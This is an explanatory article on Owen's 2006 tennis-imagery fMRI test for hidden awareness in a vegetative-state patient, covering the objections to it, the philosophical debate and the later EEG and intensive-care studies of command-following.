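# Owen's tennis-imagery test for hidden awareness in the vegetative state

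## The 2006 experiment and the reasoning behind it

The tennis-imagery test is used to look for awareness in people who show no outward sign of it after a severe brain injury. Researchers ask the patient to imagine playing tennis while a scanner records brain activity, then compare the recording with those of healthy people who followed the same instruction. Adrian Owen, a neuroscientist then at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues in Cambridge and Liège published the first positive result in *Science* in September 2006, in a one-page paper titled *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*. It described one patient, whose diagnosis implied that she had no awareness at all. Owen's team concluded that she was aware, and neurologists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the scan justified that conclusion.

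The patient was a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe head injury in a road accident in July 2005. Owen calls her "Carol" in *Into the Gray Zone*, a book that Western University, his later employer, described when it was published in 2017. According to The Sunday Times's review of the book, two cars hit her as she crossed a busy road. The medical details come from *Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Detect Covert Awareness* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007), a longer paper that the team published a year after the first. On arrival at hospital she scored 4 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, an emergency rating of responsiveness from 3 to 15. Her brain was swollen, with bleeding into one of its fluid-filled cavities and signs of damage in both frontal lobes and the left temporal lobe. Surgeons removed part of her skull the next day to relieve the pressure, and a month later they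 put in a shunt to drain fluid. When the team scanned her in early January 2006, she had been unresponsive for more than five months.

### The diagnosis and how often it errs

Doctors call the conditions that can follow such an injury disorders of consciousness. In a coma, the patient's eyes stay closed and nothing rouses them, but this lasts no more than days or weeks. Some patients then pass into the vegetative state. They open their eyes, sleep and wake, and keep the automatic functions that let them survive with medical care, but their behavior shows no sign of awareness. Patients in the minimally conscious state show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Doctors call this state "plus" if the patient shows evidence of language, such as obeying a spoken command, and "minus" otherwise.

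Many clinicians now say "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" instead of "vegetative state". *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, the 2010 paper that proposed the new name, argues that the old one is unintentionally insulting and that people often confuse "persistent" with "permanent". Carol's state did not count as permanent under British or US guidelines, which reserve that word for patients who are still vegetative twelve months after a traumatic injury, or six months after the brain has gone without oxygen. Owen and colleagues note that almost 20 per cent of patients with traumatic injuries at her stage go on to recover consciousness. Some months after the scan, she began to show faint behavioural signs of awareness, which is equally consistent with her having been aware all along and with awareness returning in the meantime.

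Doctors diagnose the vegetative state by elimination. The patient must show no "sustained, reproducible, purposeful, or voluntary behavioral response" to anything they see, hear or feel, including pain, and no evidence of understanding or producing language. A multidisciplinary team examined Carol repeatedly using standardised methods and found that she met these conditions. She opened her eyes and had cycles of sleep and waking. She startled, and she had inconsistent reflex reactions to pain, threat, touch and smell. She made no limb movements that looked voluntary, did not track objects or sounds with her eyes, did not fix her gaze on anything for more than five seconds, and did not obey commands.

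This procedure can miss awareness because it infers a lack of awareness from a lack of movement. A patient who understands the command and tries to obey, but cannot move because of the injury, looks the same at the bedside as a patient with no awareness at all. Something similar happens in locked-in syndrome, in which a fully conscious person may be able to signal only by blinking. Owen and colleagues consider a patient who has lost even that ability, and who would therefore meet the definition of the vegetative state and have no way to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

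Doctors also miss visible behaviour. Between October 2005 and January 2007, the period in which Owen's team scanned Carol, Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues compared clinical teams' everyday diagnoses in Belgium with results from the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the standard bedside examination. They reported the results in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (2009). The scale scores hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal, with a total from 0 to 23. A purposeful response in any of these areas except arousal means that the patient is not classed as vegetative, but the examiner has to see it repeatedly. A response to a command, for example, counts only if the patient gives it on three out of four trials. Of 44 patients whom the clinical teams unanimously considered vegetative, 18 (41 per cent) turned out to be minimally conscious.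 In eight of those 18, the only sign was purposeful eye movement.

The researchers knew each patient's existing diagnosis before they began, which may have encouraged them to find what others had overlooked. Later work gives a similar figure, however. In China, Wang, Hu and colleagues examined 89 patients with a clinical diagnosis of vegetative state (*The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, 2020). The team reclassified 22 of them (24.7 per cent) as minimally conscious after one session with the scale, and 34 (38.2 per cent) after five or more sessions within a week. They kept each patient's best result, so repetition could only raise the number. That is defensible in patients whose alertness comes and goes, but it also makes it more likely that a chance movement will count.

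A more careful examination can correct such errors, but it would not obviously have helped Carol, whose examiners had looked repeatedly and found no purposeful behavior. However, she was reported only as not fixing her gaze for more than five seconds, so she may have fixed it for shorter periods. Schnakers and colleagues treat visual fixation as a sign of minimal consciousness, so another examiner might already have diagnosed her as minimally conscious.

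### Why earlier scans did not settle the matter

Owen had been scanning unresponsive patients for nearly a decade by then. An early case was Kate, a young schoolteacher who had fallen into a coma after a flu-like illness and then remained in what appeared to be a vegetative state. As Scientific American's *Regaining Consciousness* recounts, Owen and colleagues showed her pictures of friends and family while she lay in a positron emission tomography scanner, which uses a radioactive tracer to map blood flow in the brain. Her brain responded much as a healthy person's does. She later recovered enough to go home, though she was severely disabled, and her recovery led Owen to look for better tests. Other groups of patients showed normal or near-normal brain activity when they heard speech.

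Owen and colleagues explain why a normal brain response to a face or to speech does not prove that a patient is aware. People do not choose to recognise a face or to understand a clearly spoken sentence in their native language, because the brain does both automatically. If it can do them without a decision, perhaps it can also do them without awareness. A normal response could then come from isolated working tissue in a patient who experiences nothing. Owen told Western University in 2024 that the early scans had always left open whether the patients were conscious, and that the way to find out was to ask for "something that can't be an automatic reflex".

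The 2006 study began with tests of the older, passive kind. The team played Carol spoken sentences and, for comparison, bursts of noise with matching acoustic properties. Speech produced more activity than noise in the same parts of both temporal lobes as in healthy listeners. The team then played sentences containing words that are ambiguous when heard, such as "The creak came from a beam in the ceiling", where the listener has to work out whether "creak" is a noise or a stream and whether "beam" is timber or light. In healthy people these sentences activate an additional region low in the left frontal lobe. They did the same in Carol, so her brain was apparently processing the meaning of the sentences as well as their sound. In the *Science* paper, the team did not infer awareness from this, because experiments on priming (in which a stimulus that people do not consciously notice affects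 their later responses), and on learning under anaesthesia and in sleep, suggest that some processing of meaning happens without awareness.

### The imagery tasks

The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) for the decisive scans. fMRI measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects the difference. Because the signal lags behind the activity by several seconds and fades slowly, researchers ask people to keep doing a task for a while and then stop. They then look for brain areas where the signal rises and falls with the instructions.

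Two tasks fitted this design. In one, Carol was to imagine playing a vigorous game of tennis, hitting forehands and backhands for the whole period. In the other, she was to imagine moving slowly from room to room in her house, picturing each piece of furniture and where it stood. The team explained both tasks at length before the scan, hoping to prompt a detailed mental picture, so that a short cue would be enough during it, either "imagine playing tennis" or "imagine visiting the rooms in your home". The third cue was "just relax". Each period of imagery lasted 30 seconds.

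Owen and colleagues chose these tasks because the two reliably activate different parts of the brain. They note that neither tennis nor houses have any special connection with consciousness. Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps plan and imagine coordinated movement; the group had found this activity in 34 healthy volunteers. Imagining a walk through the house activates the parahippocampal cortex, deep in the temporal lobe, along with the posterior parietal lobe and the lateral premotor cortex. All three help people find their way around, whether in reality or in imagination.

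The group also tested whether scans alone could reveal which task a person was doing. In *When Thoughts Become Action* (2007), Melanie Boly and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to choose one of the two tasks and keep the choice to themselves. The researchers then correctly identified every volunteer's task from the scans. The volunteers were awake, cooperative and uninjured, so the same accuracy cannot be assumed in patients. But the result shows that the two patterns differ enough to tell apart in a single person, which a test on one patient requires.

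For the patient study, 12 healthy volunteers did the same tasks as Carol. The *Science* paper reports activity that passed a threshold of p < 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is needed because the analysis divides the brain into many thousands of small volumes and tests each for a difference between imagery and rest. Without it, about one test in twenty would come out positive by chance, and activity would appear throughout the brain even if there were no real difference.

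When Carol heard the tennis instruction, her supplementary motor area became active. When she heard the instruction about the house, the activity appeared in the parahippocampal gyrus, the posterior parietal lobe and the lateral premotor cortex. Each time, the activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until the cue to rest. Owen and colleagues call her responses statistically indistinguishable from those of the volunteers.

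That phrase is weaker than it sounds, since a comparison between one person and a small group will miss all but large differences. The match between each instruction and the brain areas that responded is stronger evidence. If the team had used only one task, the result might have been a general response to hearing a voice. With two tasks, the same voice in the same scanner produced two different patterns, each matching its instruction. Owen also recalled in 2024 that Carol's brain responded the first time the team tried the test. A chance pattern in the noise would be a much more plausible explanation if they had scanned dozens of patients and published the one success.

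### From the scan to awareness

Owen and colleagues do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. At the bedside, a patient who reliably does what a spoken command asks counts as aware.
2. Movement matters here only as a sign that the patient has understood the command and decided to act on it. Activity in the brain can be a sign of the same thing.
3. Imagining tennis and imagining a walk through the house each produce a distinctive, sustained pattern of brain activity, and no automatic process is known to produce these patterns in response to the instructions.
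4. Carol's brain produced the tennis pattern after the tennis instruction and the house pattern after the house instruction, and kept each up until the cue to rest.
5. She therefore understood the instructions and chose to follow them.
6. She was therefore aware of herself and her surroundings.

The argument begins with ordinary medical practice, which gives it much of its appeal. Owen and colleagues hold that, philosophy aside, the only reliable way to find out whether another being is aware is to ask and look for a reply, either in speech or in a signal such as a blink. If Carol had raised a hand when told to on three trials out of four, her doctors would have changed the diagnosis without demanding proof that the movement was conscious. Anyone who accepts the raised hand as evidence of awareness but rejects the scan needs to explain the difference.

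The two differ, though, in how much interpretation they require. Anyone in the room can see a hand go up, but the team had to infer that Carol was imagining tennis from activity in a brain region that also takes part in other things. Neuroscientists call this a reverse inference because it runs from brain activity back to the mental act, and it is only as good as the case for ruling out other causes of the same activity. The argument therefore depends most on its third step, which critics challenged by arguing that the words "tennis" and "house" could have set off the activity automatically.

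Owen and colleagues first write that Carol's decision to cooperate "confirmed beyond any doubt" that she was conscious. A little later in the same paper, after considering the sceptics, they call her awareness the "most parsimonious explanation" of the scans. The second wording fits the argument better, because steps three to five identify the best available explanation of a pattern in the data, which can be very probable without being beyond doubt. The first wording also treats the bedside rule as proof of consciousness, when it is a convention for making diagnoses.

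Owen and his colleagues warned that a scan showing no response is not evidence that a patient lacks awareness, because the patient may have fallen asleep in the scanner, or may not have heard the instructions properly or understood them. They expected most vegetative patients to show no response, and thought an ordinary structural scan would often reveal enough damage to make the test pointless. But they saw little reason to think Carol was unique, and by 2007 they had a second case, a man with a traumatic injury and no purposeful behaviour. When he was asked to imagine playing soccer, parts of his supplementary motor cortex showed consistent activity that fitted real or imagined leg movement.

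In practice, the rule about negative results means that the test can overturn a diagnosis of vegetative state but cannot confirm one. A negative scan might still be slight evidence against awareness, how slight depending on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of aware patients it detects. Nobody could have estimated that sensitivity in 2006, because only one patient had been scanned and there was no independent way to know which other patients were aware.

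## Objections and replies on what the scan showed

*Science* received two critical comments within ten days of the paper's publication and printed both in March 2007 with a reply from Owen's team. The critics doubted that Carol had followed the instructions, and two of them also questioned whether she had made any decision to do so. Philosophers later pursued both questions and also asked whether an intentional response implies phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in her state. An objection can succeed on one of these questions without settling the others.

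### The automatic-response hypothesis

Each instruction ended with what Carol had to imagine, "tennis" or "home". Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, suggested that this last word could have triggered the activity unconsciously in a patient who never took the sentence as an instruction. If so, step 3 of Owen's argument fails, because an automatic process would produce the patterns.

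Greenberg, a psychologist in Los Angeles, proposed two sentences to test the idea. "Sharleen was playing tennis" mentions the game but contains no instruction, so a tennis pattern after it would count against Owen's interpretation. "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis" ends with "tennis" but tells the patient to imagine the house. A patient who understood it should show the house pattern, while a brain that merely reacted to the final word should show the tennis pattern. The second sentence is imperfect because a cooperative listener might picture the game first, but Greenberg also wanted to compare the patient with healthy people.

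Nachev and Husain (2007), neuroscientists in London, objected in a comment to inferring a mental act from brain activity (reverse inference), because a pattern that accompanies imagining tennis might also occur without it. They pointed to many experiments in which the brain areas for an action became active when people merely encountered something associated with that action, sometimes without noticing it. They also criticised the use of "just relax" as the comparison instruction, because it differs from the tennis instruction in its wording as well as in what it asks for. "Do not imagine playing tennis" would have kept the key words the same.

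Nachev and Husain's last objection is to step 5, that Carol chose to follow the instructions. They argue that one cannot speak of a decision without evidence of choice. If Carol had understood the instructions and refused, her scan would have looked like that of a patient who understood nothing, so the experiment could not have detected a refusal.

### Owen's reply

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, accept that words such as "tennis" and "house" can trigger automatic brain responses. They argue that Carol's activity was different, first because of how long it lasted. Automatic responses to words typically fade within a few seconds, whereas hers continued for 30 seconds, until the cue to rest. Nachev and Husain had already objected that duration could not settle the matter because the fMRI signal is slow, but a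 lag of several seconds does not make a brief response last half a minute.

Owen's best point against the last-word hypothesis is how long the brain activity lasted, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The philosophers Shea and Bayne (2010), who defend the inference to consciousness in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, note that it is unclear whether the team analysed different parts of the 30-second periods separately. They also accept that a vegetative patient's brain might respond more slowly than a healthy one, although such patients' responses to sounds, words and their own names have roughly normal timing.

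Some unconscious processes may also last much longer than a reaction to a word. Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, cite an experiment in which the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues primed some volunteers with stimuli related to high performance, then gave all of them a word-finding task. The researchers interrupted the task after one minute and made everyone wait five minutes. The primed volunteers were more likely than the others to return to it, even though they could have switched to something more enjoyable. Such priming results have often been hard to reproduce and, as Levy and Savulescu acknowledge, these volunteers were fully conscious, but persistence alone still does not prove that a process is conscious.

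Owen's team also argued that the activity appeared in regions that serve imagined movement and navigation, not in regions that process words. This argument is weaker for the tennis instruction than for the house instruction. In *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, the neurologist Parashkev Nachev and the Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker (2010) point out that the supplementary motor area responds to language and to a wide range of mental tasks. It becomes active when people watch others act, when they hold back from acting themselves, and even when they are unaware of a stimulus connected with action. The same area might have responded if Carol had imagined playing chess, which is not what the team asked her to do. Nachev and Hacker give no comparable list for the parahippocampal cortex, which responded to the house instruction.

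The third part of the reply was a new scan, based on Greenberg's first suggestion. The team played sentences such as "The man played tennis" and "The man walked around his house" to one healthy volunteer. Using the same analysis as for Carol, they found no significant sustained activity in the imagery regions or anywhere else in the brain, and none in the imagery regions even when they dropped the statistical threshold.

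This control is weak evidence against the simplest version of the last-word hypothesis. It tested only one volunteer, and an injured brain may react to words differently. The volunteer had also received no instructions about using the words to guide imagery, whereas the team had explained both tasks to Carol at length. She might have learned from that briefing to associate "tennis" with the imagery, and then produced it automatically when she heard the word. She would still have had to take in the briefing, which is a lot to expect of a patient with no awareness, but the control does not rule this out. Playing the plain sentences to Carol would have been more informative, and Shea and Bayne recommend doing this with vegetative patients.

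Owen's team did not report trying the negated instruction, "do not imagine playing tennis", which is likely to make people picture tennis anyway. But if Carol had shown the tennis pattern after "imagine playing tennis" and nothing after the negated version, the last-word hypothesis would have been very hard to maintain. Later researchers used a neater contrast with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the study that the physician Peter Forgacs describes, unresponsive patients heard alternating commands to "keep opening" and "stop opening" a hand.

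### How much proof the critics can demand

Nachev and Husain had written that brain activation is not sufficient evidence of a behaviour "unless one has also shown that the same activation cannot occur without it". Owen and colleagues called this unfalsifiable, since showing it would take an infinite number of experiments. Their complaint is fair, but "unfalsifiable" is the wrong word, because a single person who showed the tennis pattern without imagining anything would falsify the claim that the pattern cannot occur without imagery. No number of experiments can prove that claim, however, so the critics' demand, taken literally, is impossible to meet. It would also rule out the bedside examination, because nobody has shown that a patient's hand can never rise after a command unless the patient understood it.

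Researchers can reasonably make a more modest demand and ask about the test's specificity, which here means the share of people not imagining tennis who correctly test negative. One healthy volunteer provides very little evidence about this.

Nachev and Hacker think the test's specificity cannot be measured in vegetative patients. Measuring it requires an independent way of knowing who is imagining and who is not, and these patients show no behaviour that could reveal this. They argue that results from healthy people cannot be used instead, because researchers need to know how these patients' brains differ. They reject Owen's appeal to the most parsimonious explanation on similar grounds. Someone who finds wet grass can infer rain because they know what usually makes grass wet, but Nachev and Hacker argue that nobody has comparable knowledge of what produces activity in a vegetative patient's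 brain, so nobody can say which explanation is most probable.

This objection threatens both step 3 and step 4, and is more serious than the last-word hypothesis because choosing better sentences would not answer it. But researchers can learn more than it implies. For instance, they can sedate healthy volunteers and see which brain responses remain. Shea and Bayne cite a study in which even moderate sedation abolished the extra activity that ambiguous sentences normally produce. If the imagery patterns also disappeared under sedation, that would be some evidence that they depend on consciousness, although sedated brains differ from injured ones.

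Nachev and Hacker give an example from injured brains. Some patients with damage to the parietal lobe can see an object on one side when it appears alone, but miss it when another object appears on the opposite side. Their visual areas still respond strongly to the objects they miss. Nachev and Hacker say that if these patients could not speak, Owen's reasoning would imply that they see everything. The example shows that brain activity can occur without awareness after an injury. However, it concerns responses to things that the experimenter shows the patient, which Owen's team had already rejected as evidence of awareness. In the imagery tasks, the team asked Carol to imagine something that was not in front of her.

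### Whether she acted intentionally

Even if Carol's brain responded to the meaning of the whole instruction, she might not have decided anything. Nachev and Hacker imagine a patient who can only repeat whatever activity the last instruction called for, until another instruction arrives. Such a patient would produce exactly the scans that Owen's team recorded, including the full 30 seconds of activity and the stop on cue. Nachev and Hacker would no more call this patient conscious than "a keyboard with sticky keys".

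Owen could reply that doctors accept a movement on command without asking whether the patient could have refused. But Nachev and Hacker hold the bedside test to the same standard. They would not infer understanding from a blink on command unless the patient responded differently to "do not blink". Their position is consistent, but it casts doubt on many diagnoses of the minimally conscious state, which rest on simple responses to commands.

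They suggest testing for choice by asking a patient to select among several tasks, and to perform a task on one occasion and refrain on another. In a 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues, *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, one patient came close to this by using the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions. Shea and Bayne say that reliable answers to biographical questions would show consciousness beyond reasonable doubt. Nachev and Hacker reply that a simple computer program could answer six such questions, so a patient who does so has shown very little. They would use a "reverse Turing test", in which observers credit a patient only with the abilities needed to explain what the patient communicates. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written conversation can pass for a person's. Jean-Dominique Bauby,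 who had locked-in syndrome, passes the reverse test easily because he dictated a book by blinking.

Shea and Bayne do not accept Owen's claim that the scan showed awareness "beyond any doubt", but they defend a weaker claim with what they call the argument from volition: Carol's response is good evidence of a voluntary act, and a voluntary act is good evidence of consciousness. Against the view that her response was automatic, they add that priming experiments have not found that whole sentences work as unconscious primes. They also reply to the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, who asked why Carol did not move if she could form intentions and had no damage to her motor pathways. Her injury may have spared some intentions and not others. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, can form intentions in response to a stimulus but have trouble forming them unprompted. Or her body may have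 been unable to carry out the movement, since many vegetative patients develop wasted muscles and stiffened joints.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson, in *Intentional action and the post-coma patient* (2014), agrees that an intentional act would be good evidence of awareness but doubts whether imagery has to be an act. A Beethoven sonata, for example, can come to mind unbidden as well as be run through deliberately. The healthy volunteers in Owen's study were imagining on purpose, so their scans do not show what unbidden images of tennis would look like. If the two kinds of imagery look alike on a scan, Carol's scan cannot show which kind she had. The obvious control would be to scan people while such images occur to them unbidden, but asking for the images makes them deliberate. Drayson also objects that Owen treats every process as either automatic or intentional, although psychologists have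 argued that a process can be neither a reflex nor under intentional control.

The best reply to Drayson appeals to timing. By Drayson's account, the team repeated each task ten times. A tune that comes to mind unbidden does not usually start on request, last half a minute and stop when someone says "relax". Even if Drayson is right, the objection counts against step 5 and does little to show that Carol had no experiences, because an unbidden image of a tennis court is normally still an experience. Such an image would not show that she was aware of the instruction or of her surroundings.

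Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, also separates consciousness from intention. He compares the responsive patients with people who have severe akinetic mutism, who cannot form and maintain intentions to act. The philosopher Neil Levy, who set out Klein's argument in the post *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, explains that the two groups have damage to much the same parts of the brain. With the right prompts, people with akinetic mutism can follow instructions and even read a text and answer questions about it, but they do nothing when left alone. If Carol was like them, she followed the instruction without being an agent in the ordinary sense, but she was probably still conscious.

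Doctors can confuse akinetic mutism with the vegetative state. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?*, a 2023 case report, describes a patient with large frontal lesions whose long unresponsiveness and disorganised EEG were compatible with the vegetative state. Carol also had signs of damage in both frontal lobes, but that is far too little evidence to diagnose her with akinetic mutism. Shea and Bayne could also accept much of Klein's account, because an intention that someone else prompts may still be an intention. Levy disagrees, because he thinks agency requires more independence from the prompt and more flexibility than these patients show.

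### From response to experience

The remaining step of the argument, step 6, infers awareness from an intentional response. Levy and Savulescu point out that "awareness" can mean two things. Information is access conscious, in the philosopher Ned Block's term, if a person can use it for reasoning, planning and decisions. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences. Following an instruction is evidence of at least some degree of access consciousness. It supports phenomenal consciousness only if the two still occur together after the injury, as they nearly always do in healthy people. Vanhaudenhuyse, Bruno and colleagues (2008), in *The challenge of disentangling reportability and phenomenal consciousness in post-comatose states*, also treat phenomenal consciousness in patients who cannot communicate as a major challenge, though they expect brain imaging to help.

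Carol reported nothing about her experiences. Naccache holds that reports of one's own mental states are the only test of consciousness in humans, and by that standard her scan is not convincing. Shea and Bayne answer that most people credit infants and many animals with experiences, although neither can report them. They also cite patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients usually deny seeing things on their left, yet spontaneously use what they saw there to guide their actions.

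A harder problem is that complex action may sometimes happen without consciousness. Levy and Savulescu describe Ken Parks, who in 1987 drove 23 kilometres through the Ontario suburbs to the home of his parents-in-law and stabbed them both, apparently in a state of automatism. If someone can drive that far unconsciously, perhaps Carol's brain could follow a short instruction unconsciously. But Levy and Savulescu concede that there is little direct evidence that people in a state of automatism lack consciousness, and they judge that, on balance, the evidence favours the view that Carol was conscious.

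Shea and Bayne's main reply is that unconscious action tends to be routine. Parks knew how to drive, whereas few people have practised imagining tennis on command. They add that even someone acting on autopilot is usually conscious of what prompts the action, as a driver is of a red light, so Carol may have heard the instruction consciously even if she did not consciously carry it out. As a stricter test, they suggest telling a patient in advance to switch between the two kinds of imagery whenever a certain tone sounds. The tone would have no association with tennis or houses, and the patient would have to remember the instruction and apply it later.

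Success on that test would make an unconscious explanation much less plausible. It would not by itself establish phenomenal consciousness, though neither does ordinary conversation. People infer that others have experiences from what they say and do, and Levy and Savulescu accept that sufficiently complex responses in a scanner would justify the same inference. But Carol's brain was badly injured, so her doctors had less reason than usual to assume that if she could still use information, she could also still experience it.

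## Later tests of command-following, 2010 to 2026

In a 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues, including Owen, a man diagnosed as vegetative answered questions from inside the scanner, which demands more of a patient than imagining tennis on request. The team first gave the tennis and house tasks to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, 23 diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious. Five patients, four of them from the vegetative group, produced brain activity that matched the instructions. All five had traumatic injuries. When the team re-examined them more thoroughly at the bedside, three showed some sign of awareness and two showed none.

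The researchers then used one kind of imagery to mean "yes" and the other to mean "no". Sixteen healthy volunteers tried this first, and the team read all their answers correctly from the scans. One of the five patients, a man injured about five years earlier, tried it next. The team asked him six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. His brain activity matched the pattern for the correct answer on five questions, but there was almost no activity in the relevant regions on the sixth. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

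This study largely avoids the last-word objection, because the cue for every reply was the same neutral word, "answer". A brain that only reacted to that word would have produced the same pattern each time, but this man's pattern changed with the facts about his family. The team did mention both kinds of imagery when explaining the code, but that cannot explain which one appeared after a given question. An automatic process would have had to retrieve the fact, convert it to yes or no, and then produce the matching imagery of tennis or a house.

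Still, the result comes from one man, and he may not have been vegetative. Extensive testing after the scan found signs of awareness that came and went, although nobody managed to communicate with him at the bedside. The study also gave an early hint that the test misses many aware people, since 30 of the 31 minimally conscious patients produced no response in the scanner, even though all 31 had shown some sign of awareness.

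In 2015 the neurologist Nicholas Schiff introduced the term cognitive motor dissociation for patients who follow no commands at the bedside but whose brain activity shows a response to them. In *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019) include patients diagnosed as comatose, vegetative or minimally conscious "minus". Doctors already regard the minimally conscious patients as aware, so the new finding for them is that they can follow commands.

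### EEG and the dispute over its statistics

fMRI is expensive, and moving a fragile patient to a scanner is risky. In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues reported a test that used EEG at the bedside. They asked 16 vegetative patients to imagine squeezing their right hand in some blocks of trials and wiggling their toes in others, with a tone to mark each trial. A computer program, called a classifier, learned from part of each patient's recording to tell "hand" trials from "toe" trials, and the team then tested it on the rest. It did better than chance for three of the 16 patients, and for nine of 12 healthy volunteers.

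Cruse's team gave its data and software to a group that included Schiff. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013) concluded that the original analysis had misjudged what chance could produce because it counted every trial as independent evidence. Trials in the same block also share other conditions, such as muscle tension or drowsiness. A classifier can use differences in these conditions to tell one block from another even if the patient is imagining nothing.

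The original analysis had also tested the classifier only on neighbouring hand and toe blocks. When Goldfine's group paired blocks that were further apart, accuracy in two of the three positive patients fell to chance or below. The group then recalculated significance by shuffling the labels of whole blocks. Only one patient's result remained significant (p = 0.0286), and none did after correction for the number of people tested.

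The correction across 16 patients is weaker evidence against the original claim than it seems. Four hand blocks and four toe blocks can be labelled in 70 ways, and swapping all the labels does not change how well a classifier separates them, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 70, or 0.0286. The patient's result reached that minimum, but no single result at that level could survive correction across 16 patients. Goldfine and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that they were trying to show only that the evidence for signals was unconvincing, not that signals were absent. Their other comparison, between task and rest, is stronger evidence against the original claim. Healthy volunteers showed the usual drop in certain rhythms over the motor cortex when they imagined moving, but none of the 16 patients did.

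In their reply, Cruse and colleagues pointed to a revised method. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, had asked a man diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years to try to move his left or right hand, with rests in between. Using only four electrodes, they found changes in his motor rhythms that followed the commands. The test was simpler and more practical, but it could not validate the three earlier results.

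In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often such analyses raise false alarms. They ran ten published EEG methods on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result had to be false. They used recordings from 974 patients, then from 730 new ones. Cruse's 2011 method, which they could run only on longer recordings, flagged about 2 per cent of the new patients. That rate is low, but higher than the 0.5 per cent the method's own rule implies.

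Goldfine's 2011 method, which the reanalysis had used to compare task with rest, did much worse and flagged 23.3 per cent of the first group. It also treated related measurements as independent. This fault does not weaken the reanalysis, because the method flagged none of Cruse's 16 patients. The fault is also easy to fix. A corrected version flagged 0.8 per cent of the new patients and still detected imagery in 93.4 per cent of sessions with stroke patients performing a real task.

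### Testing in intensive care

Most of the patients in these studies had been injured months or years earlier, but in intensive care, doctors and families often have to decide within days whether to continue life support. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury* (2019), Claassen, Doyle and colleagues tested 104 patients in New York who did not respond to commands. For each patient, the team trained a classifier to distinguish the EEG after a command to keep opening a hand from the EEG after a command to stop. The classifier succeeded in 16 patients (15 per cent), a median of four days after injury.

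Some of those 16 are probably false positives. The team counted a result as positive if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Claassen and colleagues acknowledge that even if none of the 104 patients had been following the commands, about five would have been expected to test positive (104 × 0.05). Sixteen is far too many for chance alone, but about a third of the positive results could be wrong, and a family cannot tell from this calculation whether their relative's result is one of them. The estimate of five assumes that the threshold works as intended. When Gorenshtein and colleagues ran this method without commands, it flagged 6.9 per cent of the first group and 3.4 per cent of the second, which would mean between four and seven false positives among 104 patients.

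The patients' later recovery is some evidence that the test detected something real. After a year, 44 per cent of those with a response could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14 per cent of the others, according to Physician's Weekly (2019). False positives would tend to shrink that difference. However, the groups were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.2 to 17.1. Patients with less brain damage might also recover more often and produce a more orderly EEG, whether or not they were aware during the test.

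A classifier will use any difference it finds, including a twitch or an automatic reaction to the sound of the words. In a 2019 account by Columbia University Irving Medical Center, where he works, Claassen warned that a badly designed test or analysis could mistake such artifacts for brain activation. Intensive care adds electrical noise, coughing, involuntary jerks and seizures. Real responses are also easier to miss there. Rohaut and colleagues note that sedation, pain or delirium can keep a conscious patient from following the command.

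Each repeat of a negative test, like each repeat of a bedside examination, is another chance of a false positive. Gorenshtein and colleagues examined an EEG test that has a lenient threshold and asks patients to count certain stimuli. Without any instruction, 14.1 per cent of patients passed on a single run, and 62.9 per cent passed at least once in seven runs. A positive result on the seventh attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than one on the first, unless the threshold accounts for the other six.

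Other groups have looked for equipment that is easier to use at the bedside. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) reports on a portable device that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. It detected activity after motor commands in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients. These 8 were more likely than the others to follow commands within a week, but the difference was not statistically significant.

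### The six-centre study

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, combined fMRI and EEG data from 353 adults, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. At the bedside, 241 of them neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly, but 60 of these (25 per cent) responded to commands on fMRI, EEG or both. The other 112 did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, yet only 43 of them (38 per cent) responded on either test.

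| Tests given | Responded, among patients who followed no command at the bedside | Responded, among patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

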